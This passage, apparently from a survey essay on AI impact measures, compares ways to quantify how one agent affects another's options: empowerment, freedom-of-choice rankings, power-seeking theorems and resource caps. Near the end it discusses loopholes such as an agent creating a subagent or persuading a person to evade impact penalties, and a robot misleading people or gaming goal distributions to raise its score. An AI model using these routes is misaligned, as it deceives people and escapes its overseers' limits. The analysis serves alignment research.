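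Nobody would install such a lock, and a modeller could break the loop by preventing the answer from influencing anything that affects B. That isn't possible with an impact penalty, because A uses the calculated effect to decide what to do to B. Often some answer remains correct after A has acted on it, but the calculator then has to find that answer as well as count the states.

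## A pendulum: worlds with infinitely many reachable states

A Sokoban warehouse has a finite number of arrangements, though there may be more than any computer could list. A pendulum has infinitely many states, even though two numbers, its angle and its speed, describe it completely.

Suppose B controls a motor that can move a pendulum to any angle from 0 to 40 degrees, and A installs a stop at 20 degrees. B can no longer reach the angles above 20, but counting the reachable angles doesn't measure this loss. Doubling every angle from 0 to 20 gives every angle from 0 to 40, so the two ranges contain equally many angles, and subtracting one infinite number from the other has no defined answer.

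We could divide the angles into cells and count those. With cells one degree wide, the stop reduces the cells B can reach from 40 to 20. With cells a tenth of a degree wide, it reduces them from 400 to 200, so A's effect, counted in lost cells, is ten times as large for the same stop. The ratio is the same in both cases, since B keeps half of the cells and loses one bit, but this holds only if every cell has the same width in degrees.

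### Which of two ranges is longer

Suppose B has a device that can play any tone from 1 to 2 kilohertz, and A swaps it for one that can play any tone from 10 to 12 kilohertz. Measured in kilohertz, the length of B's range doubles from 1 to 2. Musicians measure the same tones in octaves. Each octave is a doubling of the frequency, so a range's length in octaves is the base-2 logarithm of its highest frequency divided by its lowest. Measured this way, B's range shrinks from log₂(2/1) = 1 octave to log₂(12/10) ≈ 0.26 octaves, a loss of almost three quarters.

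The pendulum has the same problem. Swinging a metre-long pendulum ten degrees up from the bottom raises its tip by 1.5 centimetres, while swinging it through the ten degrees centred on the horizontal raises it by 17. A modeller who records angles treats these two ranges as equal, but one who records heights treats the second as about eleven times as large.

Entropy also depends on the units. If B is equally likely to end anywhere in a range of length L, the entropy is log₂ L, which is 1 bit for a length of 2 and −1 bit for a length of ½. Entropic choice, the reward in the helper experiments, would therefore change with the units. A change of units doesn't affect the information that B's actions X carry about the outcome Y, H(Y) − H(Y|X), because it shifts both terms by the same amount. But if B's action fixes the angle exactly, H(Y|X) is minus infinity and the information is infinite. It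 is finite only if something blurs the outcome.

### Noise sets the resolution

Suppose a sensor reads the pendulum's angle with a random error that follows a normal distribution. Information theory has a standard formula for the capacity of such a channel, known as a Gaussian channel:

C = ½ log₂(1 + S/N)

S is the largest variance allowed for the angles B chooses, and N is the variance of the error. If S/N is 15, the capacity is 2 bits, equivalent to a choice among four perfectly distinguishable outcomes. If a better sensor halves the standard deviation of the error, N falls to a quarter of its value and S/N rises to 60. The capacity is then 2.97 bits, equivalent to about eight distinguishable outcomes. B's measured options nearly double even though the motor is unchanged.

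A's effect can depend less on the sensor than the total does. If A's stop halves the standard deviation of the angles B can choose, B loses 0.88 bits with the old sensor and 0.97 with the new one, and the loss never exceeds 1 bit however fine the sensor. But if A removes a whole direction of movement, the loss has no upper limit as the sensors improve. For example, if B has a robot arm with two such joints and A locks one of them, B loses 2 bits with the old sensors and 2.97 with the new ones.

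Noise also brings back the question of scale. If a listener can tell tones apart when they differ by 0.1 kilohertz, the range from 1 to 2 kilohertz holds about 10 distinguishable tones and the range from 10 to 12 holds about 20. If the listener needs a difference of 5 per cent, the first range holds about 14 and the second fewer than 4. A real listener's hearing determines which rule applies, but a modeller who adds noise only to keep the answer finite has to choose the rule.

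In finite worlds, the choice of description can change the result only by a limited amount. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky 2026, a working draft) proves that the empowerment values calculated from two descriptions of the same state can't differ by more than the uncertainty that one description leaves about the other. If one description records the angle to the nearest degree and another to the nearest tenth, the two values differ by at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. There is no such limit for a continuous angle, because it can always be recorded more finely.

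### Five torques and 200 samples

Jung, Polani and Stone worked out how to do the calculation for a pendulum, with noise supplied by hand, in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. They simulated a one-metre pole with a mass of one kilogram and a motor that applies at most 5 newton-metres. Holding the pole level takes 9.81, so the motor can't lift it straight to the top and has to swing it back and forth first. For a given starting state, their program goes through four steps:

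1. It allows only five torques (−5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 and 5 newton-metres) and lists every sequence of three, which makes 125.
2. It predicts the end state of each sequence and surrounds it with a bell-shaped cloud of possible end states.
3. It draws 200 end states from each cloud and calculates how likely each one would have been under all 125 sequences.
4. It searches for the best probabilities to give the sequences, starting with equal ones.

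The search in the last step is the Blahut–Arimoto procedure. In each round, it updates the probability p(x) of every sequence x by the rule

new p(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(d(x))

where d(x) is the average, over the 200 samples, of the logarithm of how much likelier the end state is under x than under the current mixture of sequences. Sequences with distinctive results gain probability and interchangeable ones lose it. The program stops after 150 rounds, or sooner if the estimate has settled.

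Without the clouds, the calculation would be useless, because different torques nearly always lead to at least slightly different end states, and every starting state would score the maximum, log₂ 125 = 6.97 bits. For the pendulum, Jung and colleagues gave the clouds a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate, which is 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) for the angle and 0.1 radians per second for the speed. Using the same number for both is a choice of scale, since angle and speed have different units.

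The program controlled the pole by picking whichever torque led to the state with the highest empowerment. The pole swung up and stayed balanced for the whole 20-second run, moving almost as it did under a controller designed to reach the top as fast as possible. An upright pole has high empowerment because gravity magnifies small differences in torque there. Without friction, a steady torque of 1 newton-metre applied for 0.6 seconds moves an upright pole about 14 degrees and a hanging pole about 8 degrees.

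The same method kept a simulated bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions. When the bicycle started upright but tipping at 20 degrees a second, it recovered if it was tipping one way but fell if it was tipping the other. Jung and colleagues traced this difference to sampling error, and more samples fixed it. The method also got a two-part robot gymnast into a handstand, although one of the gymnast's three available actions was a ready-made balancing controller.

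These runs used the true equations of motion. In another test, on the pendulum alone, the program had to learn them. It used Gaussian process regression, which fits a smooth curve to past observations and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, with a separate model for each of the ten combinations of torque and state variable. The program balanced the pole consistently after three episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that was given the goal, needed 23 episodes with a coarse grid over the state space and 165 with the finest grid, though it scored better in the end.

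The calculation needs a lot of computing power. Step 3 requires 125 × 125 × 200, or about 3.1 million, probability densities, and the program repeats this step for each of the five possible next states. Looking six steps ahead instead of three would raise the number of sequences to 15,625 and the number of densities to 49 billion. Storing those densities at eight bytes each would take about 390 gigabytes. Adding motors causes the same problem. A robot arm with seven motors and five torques for each would have 78,125 possible actions in a single step.

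Choosing the noise is harder than getting enough computing power. If the clouds are small compared with the distances between them, every sequence counts as distinct, and if they are large, the sequences become hard to tell apart. Jung and colleagues had no general theory for setting the noise, the horizon and the length of a step, so they chose them for each task by trial and error. That is acceptable for a controller, because anyone can see whether the pole stays up, but someone measuring A's effect on B has no similar way to check that the settings are right.

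The result is also neither an upper nor a lower bound on empowerment. Allowing only five torques can lower the result but not raise it. The learned model tends to raise it, because the model carries forward only the average prediction at each step, which makes the end states look more certain than they are. Sampling error can raise or lower it.

### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the enumeration by turning the calculation round. Information is symmetrical, so it also equals

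I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the uncertainty about what B did that remains after seeing where B ended up. They train a neural network, the decoder, to look at the start and end states and guess B's actions. If q(X|Y) is the probability that the decoder gives to the actions B really took, then

I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) + E[log₂ q(X|Y)]

where E is the average over many runs. Suppose B chooses evenly among four sequences, so H(X) is 2 bits, and each sequence leads to a different place. A perfect decoder gives the right sequence a probability of 1, and the estimate is 2 bits. A half-trained decoder that gives it a probability of ½ yields 1 bit. A bad decoder can make B look less empowered than it is, but never more, so this is a lower bound. It is exact when the decoder's probabilities are the true ones.

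The guarantee doesn't cover the method's final figure. To save time, Mohamed and Rezende train another network to output the maximised bound directly, and its output can be too high or too low. They also found that the maximised value can grow without limit in continuous worlds, because B's actions can become ever more varied. They prevent this by capping H(X), so the modeller again has to choose a setting.

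They compared the method with exact values in simulated rooms with at most 400 positions, which the program received only as images of 20 by 20 pixels. In a world of two rooms, the correlation between estimated and exact empowerment was 1.00, but R², a measure of how much of the variation the estimates account for, was 0.90. This can happen when the estimates rank the positions correctly but are somewhat off in size. An agent can still use such estimates to choose where to go, because it needs only the ranking.

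The computation needed for the exact method grows exponentially with the horizon and with the square of the number of states, and a black-and-white image of that size has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states. The computation needed for the network grows only in proportion to the horizon, so Mohamed and Rezende could try it in a continuous physics simulation, where a predator chased the agent and a capture sent the agent to a random place. The predator thus reduces the agent's options, because nothing the captured agent does affects where it lands. The estimated empowerment was highest away from the predator, and the agent learned to escape. They had no exact value to compare the estimate with.

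Even a guaranteed lower bound would be of limited use for measuring A's effect, because that effect is the difference between two values. If the decoder guesses B's actions well with the stop in place and poorly without it, the estimate could show that B gained control when B actually lost it.

### Telling real futures from decoys

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses a contrastive estimate, which replaces guessing actions with recognising futures. A neural network receives the current state, both agents' current actions and a batch of later states, only one of which really followed. It learns to give that one the highest score. A second score does the same job without seeing the person's action. When training is complete, the difference between the two scores for a later state g is

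log [P(g | s, person's action) / P(g | s)] + constant

where s is the current state and the assistant's action is the same in both probabilities. If g follows 4 per cent of the time in general and 16 per cent of the time after a particular action, the ratio is 4 and the logarithm is 2 bits. Averaged over many actions and outcomes, the logarithm is the information that the person's current action carries about the future. The assistant's reward is the difference between the scores, so its training favours states where that information is high.

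This approach suits continuous worlds and images because the network estimates a ratio of probabilities rather than a single probability, and a change of scale cancels out of the ratio. However, the value of the constant is unknown, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. An assistant can ignore the constant when comparing its own actions. Comparing how much two assistants change a person's control is harder. Different assistants lead to different futures, so the network would need training on each, and the constant might not be the same both times.

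The experiments, on the grid with heavy blocks and in Overcooked, tested whether the assistant helped. In Overcooked, it worked from images, and the cramped kitchen was one of three:

| Kitchen | Contrastive estimate | Guessing the cook's reward | Variance of random futures | Random movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
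| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The contrastive method did best in all three kitchens, although its lead in the first is only a little over twice the stated uncertainty of its score. In Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. This fits the objective because it makes the cook's choice of pot matter more.

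The paper also cites the block grid results as evidence that the method estimates empowerment well. Those results measure success at the task, so they are indirect evidence at best. Comparing the estimates with exact values, as Mohamed and Rezende did, is a better test, and the block grid with two blocks is small enough to calculate the exact values.

### Empowerment as a radius

None of these methods defines what it means for one continuous situation to offer more options than another. Ji and colleagues give a definition that doesn't require counting. They let B choose among skills, which are rules for reacting to the state, instead of fixed sequences of actions. They then consider B's state at a random stopping time, whose distribution depends on the discount factor γ. Each skill gives a probability distribution over B's state at that time, and potential empowerment is the most information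 that B's choice of skill can carry about that state.

Their main theorem turns this into a distance:

potential empowerment = min over q of max over p of D(p‖q)

Here p is any distribution that B can bring about, and q is the forecast of someone who doesn't know which skill B has chosen. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits of surprise for a forecaster who expects q when the truth is p. The best forecast makes the largest divergence from any p as small as possible, and empowerment is that largest divergence, like the radius of a ball centered on the best forecast. The same identity holds for the corridor, where the horizon is fixed at six steps. With the door open, the best forecast gives each cell a probability of 1/7, and the forecaster's surprise is log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits whichever cell B picks.

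This removes the need for a finite list of states. The radius compares distributions instead of counting points, a general version of the theorem covers continuous states, and stretching the coordinates doesn't change the divergence. Ji and colleagues use the radius to explain why agents that seek empowerment head for central places, which need not be in the middle of the room. In one of their grids, the agent needed a key to enter some squares, and it fetched the key before going to the centre.

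The radius can still be infinite. If each skill takes B to its own exact point on a continuous line, no forecast can limit the surprise, so the noiseless pendulum remains a problem. The theorem doesn't make the calculation easy either. A grid of 25 squares with five actions has up to 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, fixed policies. Ji and colleagues sampled 500 random directions for each starting square and kept the best policy for each direction, which gives a lower bound. They experimented only on small grids, and write that they know of no method that maximises potential empowerment at scale in high-dimensional continuous worlds. The methods that do scale, such as contrastive ones, work with effective empowerment.

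Ji and colleagues also prove that, in finite worlds, a larger radius is useful to B on average. Suppose every state gets a random reward from a bell curve whose variance equals the number of states, and B then picks its best skill. B's expected reward is at least about half the information its skills carry, measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

A larger radius doesn't always mean a larger reward. In the paper's example, one starting state lets B choose between two end states with certainty, which gives 1 bit of information. Another lets B aim at any of three end states and hit the target 77 per cent of the time, which gives only 0.57 bits. Yet the second has the higher expected reward, 0.95 compared with 0.80. This reversal depends on giving the rewards a larger variance when there are three end states. With equal variances, the first starting state has the slightly higher expected reward,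 0.56 compared with 0.55. But if the hit rate rises to 80 per cent, the second again has the higher expected reward, 0.59 compared with 0.56, even though its information rises only to 0.66 bits.

In continuous worlds, even the guarantee about averages fails. Suppose A gives B a dial that sets a pointer to any of a million exact positions, all within a millimetre of the same spot. At γ = 0.95, B's empowerment is 0.95 × log₂ 1,000,000, or 18.9 bits, compared with 2.81 for the whole corridor with its door open. But if B's reward changes by at most one point per metre, the rewards at the best and worst settings differ by less than 0.002 points.

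## A train and two cars: whether every option counts the same

The dial with a million settings gave B far more empowerment than the whole corridor did, but almost nothing worth having. The same problem can arise with only three options and no continuous states. Economists met it when they tried to measure how much freedom of choice a person has. They call the collection of things a person can choose from an opportunity set, and ask which of two sets offers more freedom.

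Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms allow only one ranking, which always puts the set with more options first. They called this principle "naive" themselves. The axioms are:

1. No choice: any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom, whatever the options are.
2. Some choice: a set of two options offers more freedom than a set containing only one of them.
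3. Independence: adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom, or whether they tie.

The proof first shows that sets of equal size tie. Sets of one option tie by the first axiom. Suppose all sets of n options tie, and take two sets of n + 1. If they share an option, removing it from both leaves two sets of n, which tie. By independence, they still tie when we put the option back. If they share nothing, we swap one option in the second set for one from the first. The altered set shares an option with each original set, so it ties with both, and the originals must tie with each other.

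It remains to show that larger sets rank higher. By the second axiom, {x, y} ranks above {x}. Adding the same options to both sets, one at a time, shows that any set ranks above the same set with one option removed. Since sets of equal size tie, it follows that sets are ranked by how many options they contain.

### The second car

In *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, Bervoets and Gravel (2006) describe a traveller who can go to another city by train, in a blue car or in a red car. Suppose B is that traveller. By the first axiom, B has the same freedom with only the train as with only the blue car. Independence then requires the two sets to stay tied when the red car is added to both, so "train or red car" offers no more freedom than "blue car or red car". Most people would disagree, because a red car adds little for someone who already has a blue one. Independence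 can't reflect that difference, because it makes an option add the same amount of freedom whatever else is in the set.

We can check that independence causes the problem by finding a ranking that satisfies the other two axioms and gets the example right. Bervoets and Gravel analyse one, the maxi-max criterion, which compares sets by their two most dissimilar options. It ranks the train and the red car above the two cars. But in their example with walking, cycling, driving and the train, the most dissimilar pair is walking and the train, so it ranks those two alone as equal in diversity to all four. If A took away B's bicycle and car, the measured effect would be zero. Bervoets and Gravel suggest breaking such ties by comparing the next most dissimilar pairs.

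Empowerment, like counting, does not account for how different the options are. A free choice between two cars gives 1 bit, and so does a free choice between a car and a train. Bervoets and Gravel make the same criticism of the entropy indices that biologists use. These indices give a world split equally between two species of fly the same diversity as one split equally between chimpanzees and seahorses.

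### Freedom and the worth of options

The economist Amartya Sen objected to the first axiom as well. Someone who has to hop home on one leg seems less free than someone who has to walk home normally, although neither has a choice. Sen also argued that three options a person finds dreadful give her less freedom than three she finds excellent. If he is right, measuring freedom requires knowing something about what people value.

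A ranking of option sets that relies too much on outside information, such as B's preferences, no longer measures freedom. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom*, a set of slides on these rankings, gives indirect utility as an example of such information, which values a set at the worth of its best option. By this measure, if B likes trains best, A could take away both cars and B would lose nothing.

The philosopher Ian Carter defended the opposite view in his 1999 book *A Measure of Freedom*. He argued that people have reason to want freedom as such, because they don't know what they will want later and can be wrong about what is good for them. If freedom mattered only because of the worth of particular options, we could just talk about those options, and there would be no point in asking how much freedom someone has. Carter proposed measuring freedom by the physical extent of the actions open to a person.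 By this measure, repainting a car adds almost nothing, though the result depends on which physical quantities the modeller measures and how finely, as it did for the pendulum.

If every option counts the same, A doesn't need to know anything about B's tastes. But A could lock B out of the kitchen, give B the key to an empty cellar of the same size, and record no effect on B's options.

### Measuring how different the options are

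Other economists kept preferences out and added information about similarity. In a paper from 2000, Pattanaik and Xu sorted options into groups of similar ones and counted the groups. Weitzman, in 1992, used a numerical distance between every pair of options. In his method, the diversity of a set S is

V(S) = max over x in S of [V(S without x) + d(x, S without x)]

where d is the distance from x to the nearest remaining option, and a single option has a diversity of zero. Nehring and Puppe (2002) instead listed attributes, such as "is a mammal", gave each a weight, and added up the weights of all the attributes that appear somewhere in the set.

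The table applies these methods to the traveller, using made-up inputs. The distance is 10 between the train and either car, and 1 between the two cars. "Runs on rails" and "is a car" each have a weight of 5, while "is blue" and "is red" each have a weight of 1.

| Method | What the modeller supplies | Train, red car | Blue car, red car | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | A list of options | 2 | 2 | 3 |
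| Counting groups | Which pairs are similar | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Maxi-max | An order of pairs by dissimilarity | Joint first | Last | Joint first |
| Weitzman | A distance for every pair | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Nehring and Puppe | Attributes and their weights | 11 | 7 | 12 |

All four alternatives to counting give the right answer in this example, but only because that answer was already built into their inputs. If B needs a car to match a wedding party and each colour has a weight of 10, Nehring and Puppe's method ranks the two cars above the train and red car, with scores of 25 and 20.

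It's also doubtful that anyone could supply such precise inputs. Bervoets and Gravel point out that most biologists would say a trout resembles a salmon more than a chimpanzee resembles a bee, but probably not that one difference is exactly twice the other. Their own method needs only the order of the differences, so it can give the direction of A's effect but not its size. Weitzman's method would also need a distance for every pair of options, which means about 27 trillion distances for the corridor with its door open and twenty light switches.

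### Averaging over what B might want

A modeller can also describe what B might want, rather than how much the options differ. In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu considered all the preferences a reasonable person might have, and judged a set of options by those that would be best under at least one of these preferences. Options that no reasonable person would choose therefore don't count.

Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a similar idea for agents that act over many steps. They define the power of a state s as

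POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

The reward function R represents a goal, and V*(s) is the discounted reward that B would collect starting from s by pursuing that goal as well as possible. E averages over a probability distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward in the present state, because B gets that reward whatever it does. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

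Suppose each state in the corridor gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1. When γ is close to 1, B should walk to the best cell it can reach and stay there. The best of k such rewards averages k/(k + 1), so B's power is 3/4 with the door shut and 7/8 with it open. With the twenty light switches, opening the door adds less than a millionth to B's power, because B can reach a state with a reward close to 1 even when the door is shut. Measured by empowerment, the effect is 1.22 bits with or without the switches, if the horizon is long enough.

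How much a second car adds to the traveller's options depends on the distribution of goals we assume. If the rewards are independent, any two of the three options have an average best reward of 2/3, even if both are cars, so the result agrees with simply counting options. If we assume instead that nobody cares about colour, the two cars always get the same reward. Their average best reward is then 1/2, while the train and a car still average 2/3.

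Turner and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to avoid choosing a distribution. They take any distribution of rewards and consider every way of shuffling which state gets which reward. If the options available from one state are an exact copy of some of those from another, then the state with more options has more power in at least as many shuffled versions as the other state does. For example, one platform might lead only to the train and another to either car. A goal that gives one point for the train and nothing for the cars has three shuffled versions, and two of them favour the platform with the cars.

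This is what it means to say that most goals favour having more options. The theorem doesn't predict that most travellers would pick the platform with the cars. Its conditions are also strict. The copy has to match in timing, so this condition would generally fail if the cars were one step further away than the train. When γ is close to 1, only the states where B can end up in the long run matter, and Turner and colleagues find that this version of the theorem applies to many structured environments, such as the video game Pac-Man. Randomly generated environments are unlikely to meet the conditions. The results also assume that B can see the full state and always acts optimally.

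The shuffling treats the train and the two cars alike. Swapping the train with the blue car turns "train or red car" into "blue car or red car" and back again, so the two sets tie. Shuffling can also turn a goal for which any car will do into one for which the train and the blue car are interchangeable but the red car is not. The two goals count equally in the theorem. That is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about what the states are, but a modeller who knows that two of them are cars has information the theorem doesn't use.

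### Options that nobody would use

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* assumes that B can always find the best way to its goal. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), a short paper from a hackathon, drops this assumption and makes the choice of goals explicit. It objects to counting reachable states because an assistant could raise the count with "barren" options, such as a million new ways for B to suffer or endless ways to rearrange the sand in a desert. It also objects to counting states that B couldn't aim for. For example, most people could in principle turn a Rubik's cube into any of its patterns but don't know how.

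The paper proposes putting a probability distribution over the goals B might turn out to have and averaging how well B would do at pursuing each one. This gives an assistant a reason to keep options open, as long as B will learn more about its goals later. Suppose a box in Sokoban must go to either a red target or a blue one, with equal probability, and the player will find out which in two steps. Pushing the box to the red target now succeeds half the time, while waiting always succeeds. If the player were never going to find out, waiting would gain nothing.

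A second Sokoban example shows the difference from counting options. A helper with only five steps left can push a box into a big room, where the human could later move it to eight places, or into a corridor, where the human could move it to only two or three. The human wants the box on a target in the corridor. Counting favours the big room, but the human can never get the box from there to a target. This is a good counterexample, though the paper reports very little testing. The only agent trained was a small one, which learned to wait for a box's colour to be revealed, and the comparison with counting was played by hand.

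Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that empowerment can fail in the same way, by any margin. In their example, a robot can connect a person's controls either to seven switches that don't matter for any goal or to four goals the person might have. With the switches, the person can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each of three steps, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals, the person can reach one of the four at one of the three steps, or never reach any, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would connect the switches, and the person could never achieve anything they wanted.

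They also compared empowerment with a measure based on attainable goals in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. They left out pointless switches by making every outcome a possible goal. Even so, the two measures ranked only about four in five pairs of states in the same order.

The hackathon paper leaves open how to choose the distribution of goals. It warns that if the distribution can change, A could raise the score by steering B towards goals that are easy to satisfy. The paper suggests limiting how fast the distribution may change, perhaps to a fixed number of bits per year, which would slow this manipulation but not prevent it.

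### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham have developed the idea of attainable goals furthest, in one paper from August 2025 and another from August 2026. For them, a goal is a set of states in which B would have what it wants, such as all the states in which B has reached the city. The capability C(g) is the probability that B would attain goal g if it were pursuing it, with a discount for delay. B's individual power is

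I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals B might have. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that one certain goal counts for more than two uncertain ones.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. Each certain outcome has a capability of 1, so the sum is 2 and B has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Each coin leads to one of two outcomes of its own, so the second choice has four possible outcomes, each with a capability of 1/2. With an exponent of 2, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so B has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. With an exponent of 1, both choices would give B 1 bit. Empowerment is also 1 bit for both, because choosing a coin still rules out two of the four outcomes.

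In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham defend the exponent 2 with a symmetry argument. If B can bring about any of k outcomes for certain, it scores log₂ k bits. If chance picks the outcome and B has no say, they think the score should be −log₂ k bits, which happens only when the exponent is 2. A mechanism that put B in one of seven cells at random would score −2.81 bits, whereas its entropic choice was +2.81 bits and its empowerment was zero. The argument is elegant, but it doesn't show that people would trade certainty for variety at that rate.

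The axioms include a version of independence and a neutrality rule, under which power depends on how well B can attain its goals and not on which goals they are. When all outcomes are certain, the formula therefore reduces to counting the goals B can attain instead of its options. If the list has separate goals for arriving by train, by blue car and by red car, then "train or red car" and "blue car or red car" both score 1 bit. If the list has only "arrive by rail" and "arrive by road", then "train or red car" still scores 1 bit, but "blue car or red car" scores 0.

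Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in an appendix that a list of goals can distort the result if some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest making every state a goal, which removes the separate list. But the modeller then makes the same decision when choosing whether to include the car's colour in the description of each state.

### What the model of people must supply

To calculate a capability, A needs to know what B would do in every state for every goal on the list. In the corridor, that takes 294 probabilities, one for each combination of seven goals, fourteen states and three moves. A can learn only some of them by observing B, because B has never had some of the goals.

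In the 2025 paper's model, B acts partly from habit and partly by choosing better actions more often than worse ones, with a parameter for how reliably it does so. B's beliefs about what other people will do reflect social norms. B expects the robot to take the worst action that the robot has not promised to avoid. Heitzig and Potham include this last assumption to give the robot a reason to make promises, and they say it isn't meant to be realistic.

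If B makes mistakes, gaining options can reduce its power. Suppose B picks the action that suits its goal with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where k is the number of actions and β measures how reliable B is. With an exponent of 2, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives B the most power when k is e^β − 1, which is about 19 when β is 3. B then has 2.40 bits of power. With 100 actions, B makes so many mistakes that its power falls to 1.51 bits. This is an advantage over counting and empowerment, which would both give the 100 actions a higher score.

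One disadvantage is that A can raise people's capabilities by misleading them, because those capabilities depend on what people believe. Heitzig and Potham think their robot might do this when false beliefs about one another would help everyone attain more of their goals. They suggest penalizing the robot for the gap between what people believe and what its model predicts.

### Adding up people and moments

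Yang and colleagues gave their assistant the sum of two people's empowerment, so a large gain for the user could make up for any loss to the bystander. Heitzig and Potham combine individual power in a way that limits such trades:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people, and the parameter ξ sets how much extra weight the formula gives to those with the least power. Let ξ be 1. If the user and B have 1 bit each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and P is 0. If B falls to 0 bits and the user rises to 3, the sum is 1 + 1/8 and P is −0.17, even though the total has risen from 2 bits to 3. P would stay below 0 however much power the user gained. No amount of power given to 2^ξ − 1 others who started with 1 bit each can make up for taking one person from 1 bit to 0. That is one other person when ξ is 1, and seven when ξ is 3.

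Heitzig and Potham say this level of aversion to inequality may be extreme, but defend it as a form of minimal individual rights. It is better for a bystander than a plain sum, but it also makes the list of goals more important. If the list describes B's goals in more detail than the user's, B appears to have more power than it has, and the formula gives B less protection.

They combine moments in the same manner, and then average over chance:

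L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ^u × 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

Here u counts the steps from now, P is the combined power at each step, and γ discounts later steps. The parameter ρ penalises uncertainty, and η penalises ups and downs over time, so a steady supply of options scores higher than the same number of bits in a burst. With η and ρ set to 1 and no discounting, two days with P at 1 bit give L = 0, whereas a day at 0 followed by a day at 2 gives −0.32.

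As a side effect, both formulas lower the score with each additional person or moment, because each one adds a positive term to the sum. With ξ at 1, one person with 1 bit gives P = 1, and two such people give P = 0. A future that stops after one day at 1 bit also scores higher than one that continues for a second day at 1 bit. A designer can prevent this effect of length by comparing only futures of equal length, for instance by letting the last state repeat. The effect of adding people is harder to prevent, and Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in very large settings.

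The 2026 paper assumes a finite game without cycles, so that a program can start from the final states and work backwards. B can return to the same cell in the corridor, so the modeller has to include the time in the state. With six steps, this gives 98 states instead of 14. For larger worlds, the 2025 paper offers a reinforcement learning approximation, and the 2026 paper leaves scalable estimation and tests to a companion paper, which does not seem to have appeared by October 2026. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also mention a companion manuscript, but it is about how a robot might behave under these measures, including how it could game the choice of goals.

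### When no weights are needed

A complete ranking of sets of options requires someone to decide how much a red car adds for a person who already has a blue one. That decision can be made in the list of options, the distances between them, the distribution of goals or the description of the states.

If A gives B new options and takes none away, the best result B can achieve can't get worse for any goal, so the average can't fall, whatever distribution of goals the modeller picks. Counting similar options as one can turn the gain into a tie, as when B already has a blue car and gets a red one, but it can't turn the gain into a loss. When each set of options has something the other lacks, the way options are counted can reverse the result. Three cars are more options than a train and a car, by 3 to 2, but fewer if all cars count as one option, by 1 to 2.

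Opening the corridor door only adds options, so it counts as a gain for B however the options are weighted, unless B is so easily overwhelmed that extra cells make it worse at reaching the ones it wants. The size of the gain still depends on the weights. If A takes B's train ticket and leaves a second car in the drive, the weights also determine whether B gains or loses overall.

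## A shared stock and a deleted database: limits on resource use and on irreversible change

A usually lacks the information needed to decide how much each of B's options is worth. Designers have therefore proposed simpler limits that A could follow without knowing what B wants. The most common proposals are to cap A's use of resources such as money, energy or computing time, and to forbid changes that nobody can undo.

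### Ten units in a shared stock

Suppose A and B share a stock of ten units of some resource, and B has ten possible projects that each use one unit. If A takes nothing, B can complete any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of projects, counting the empty set. If A takes five units, B can complete any set of up to five projects.

| Units A takes | Sets B can complete | The same in bits | Sets lost to the last unit taken |
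|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 10.00 | – |
| 1 | 1,023 | 10.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 638 | 9.32 | 210 |
| 6 | 386 | 8.59 | 252 |
| 9 | 11 | 3.46 | 45 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.00 | 10 |

A fixed cap on how much A takes can be too loose or too strict. If B has the ten small projects, it loses almost nothing when A takes one unit from a stock of ten. But if B has only one project and it needs all ten units, taking one makes it impossible. If B has the ten small projects and the stock holds 1,000 units, A can take 900 without affecting B. Expressing the cap as a share of the stock doesn't help, because taking 10 per cent stopped B's only project in one case and taking 90 per cent did no harm in another.

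A better rule sets a minimum on what A leaves instead of a maximum on what it takes. If B never needs more than ten units in total, requiring A to leave ten protects B in all of these cases. A could then take nothing from the stock of ten, and 990 units from the stock of 1,000. But the designer has to know how much B needs, which is the kind of information the cap was meant to make unnecessary.

A can also do a lot of damage while using very few resources. Changing a password takes a few keystrokes, and a cheap padlock on a storeroom can keep B from everything inside. A could also use its one unit to set up a second agent, which then takes the other nine. Naiff and Goel discuss this loophole in impact measures meant to stop an agent from gaining power. These measures count only what the agent itself can do, so the agent can get round them by creating a subagent or persuading a person to act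 for it.

### Resources that serve almost any goal

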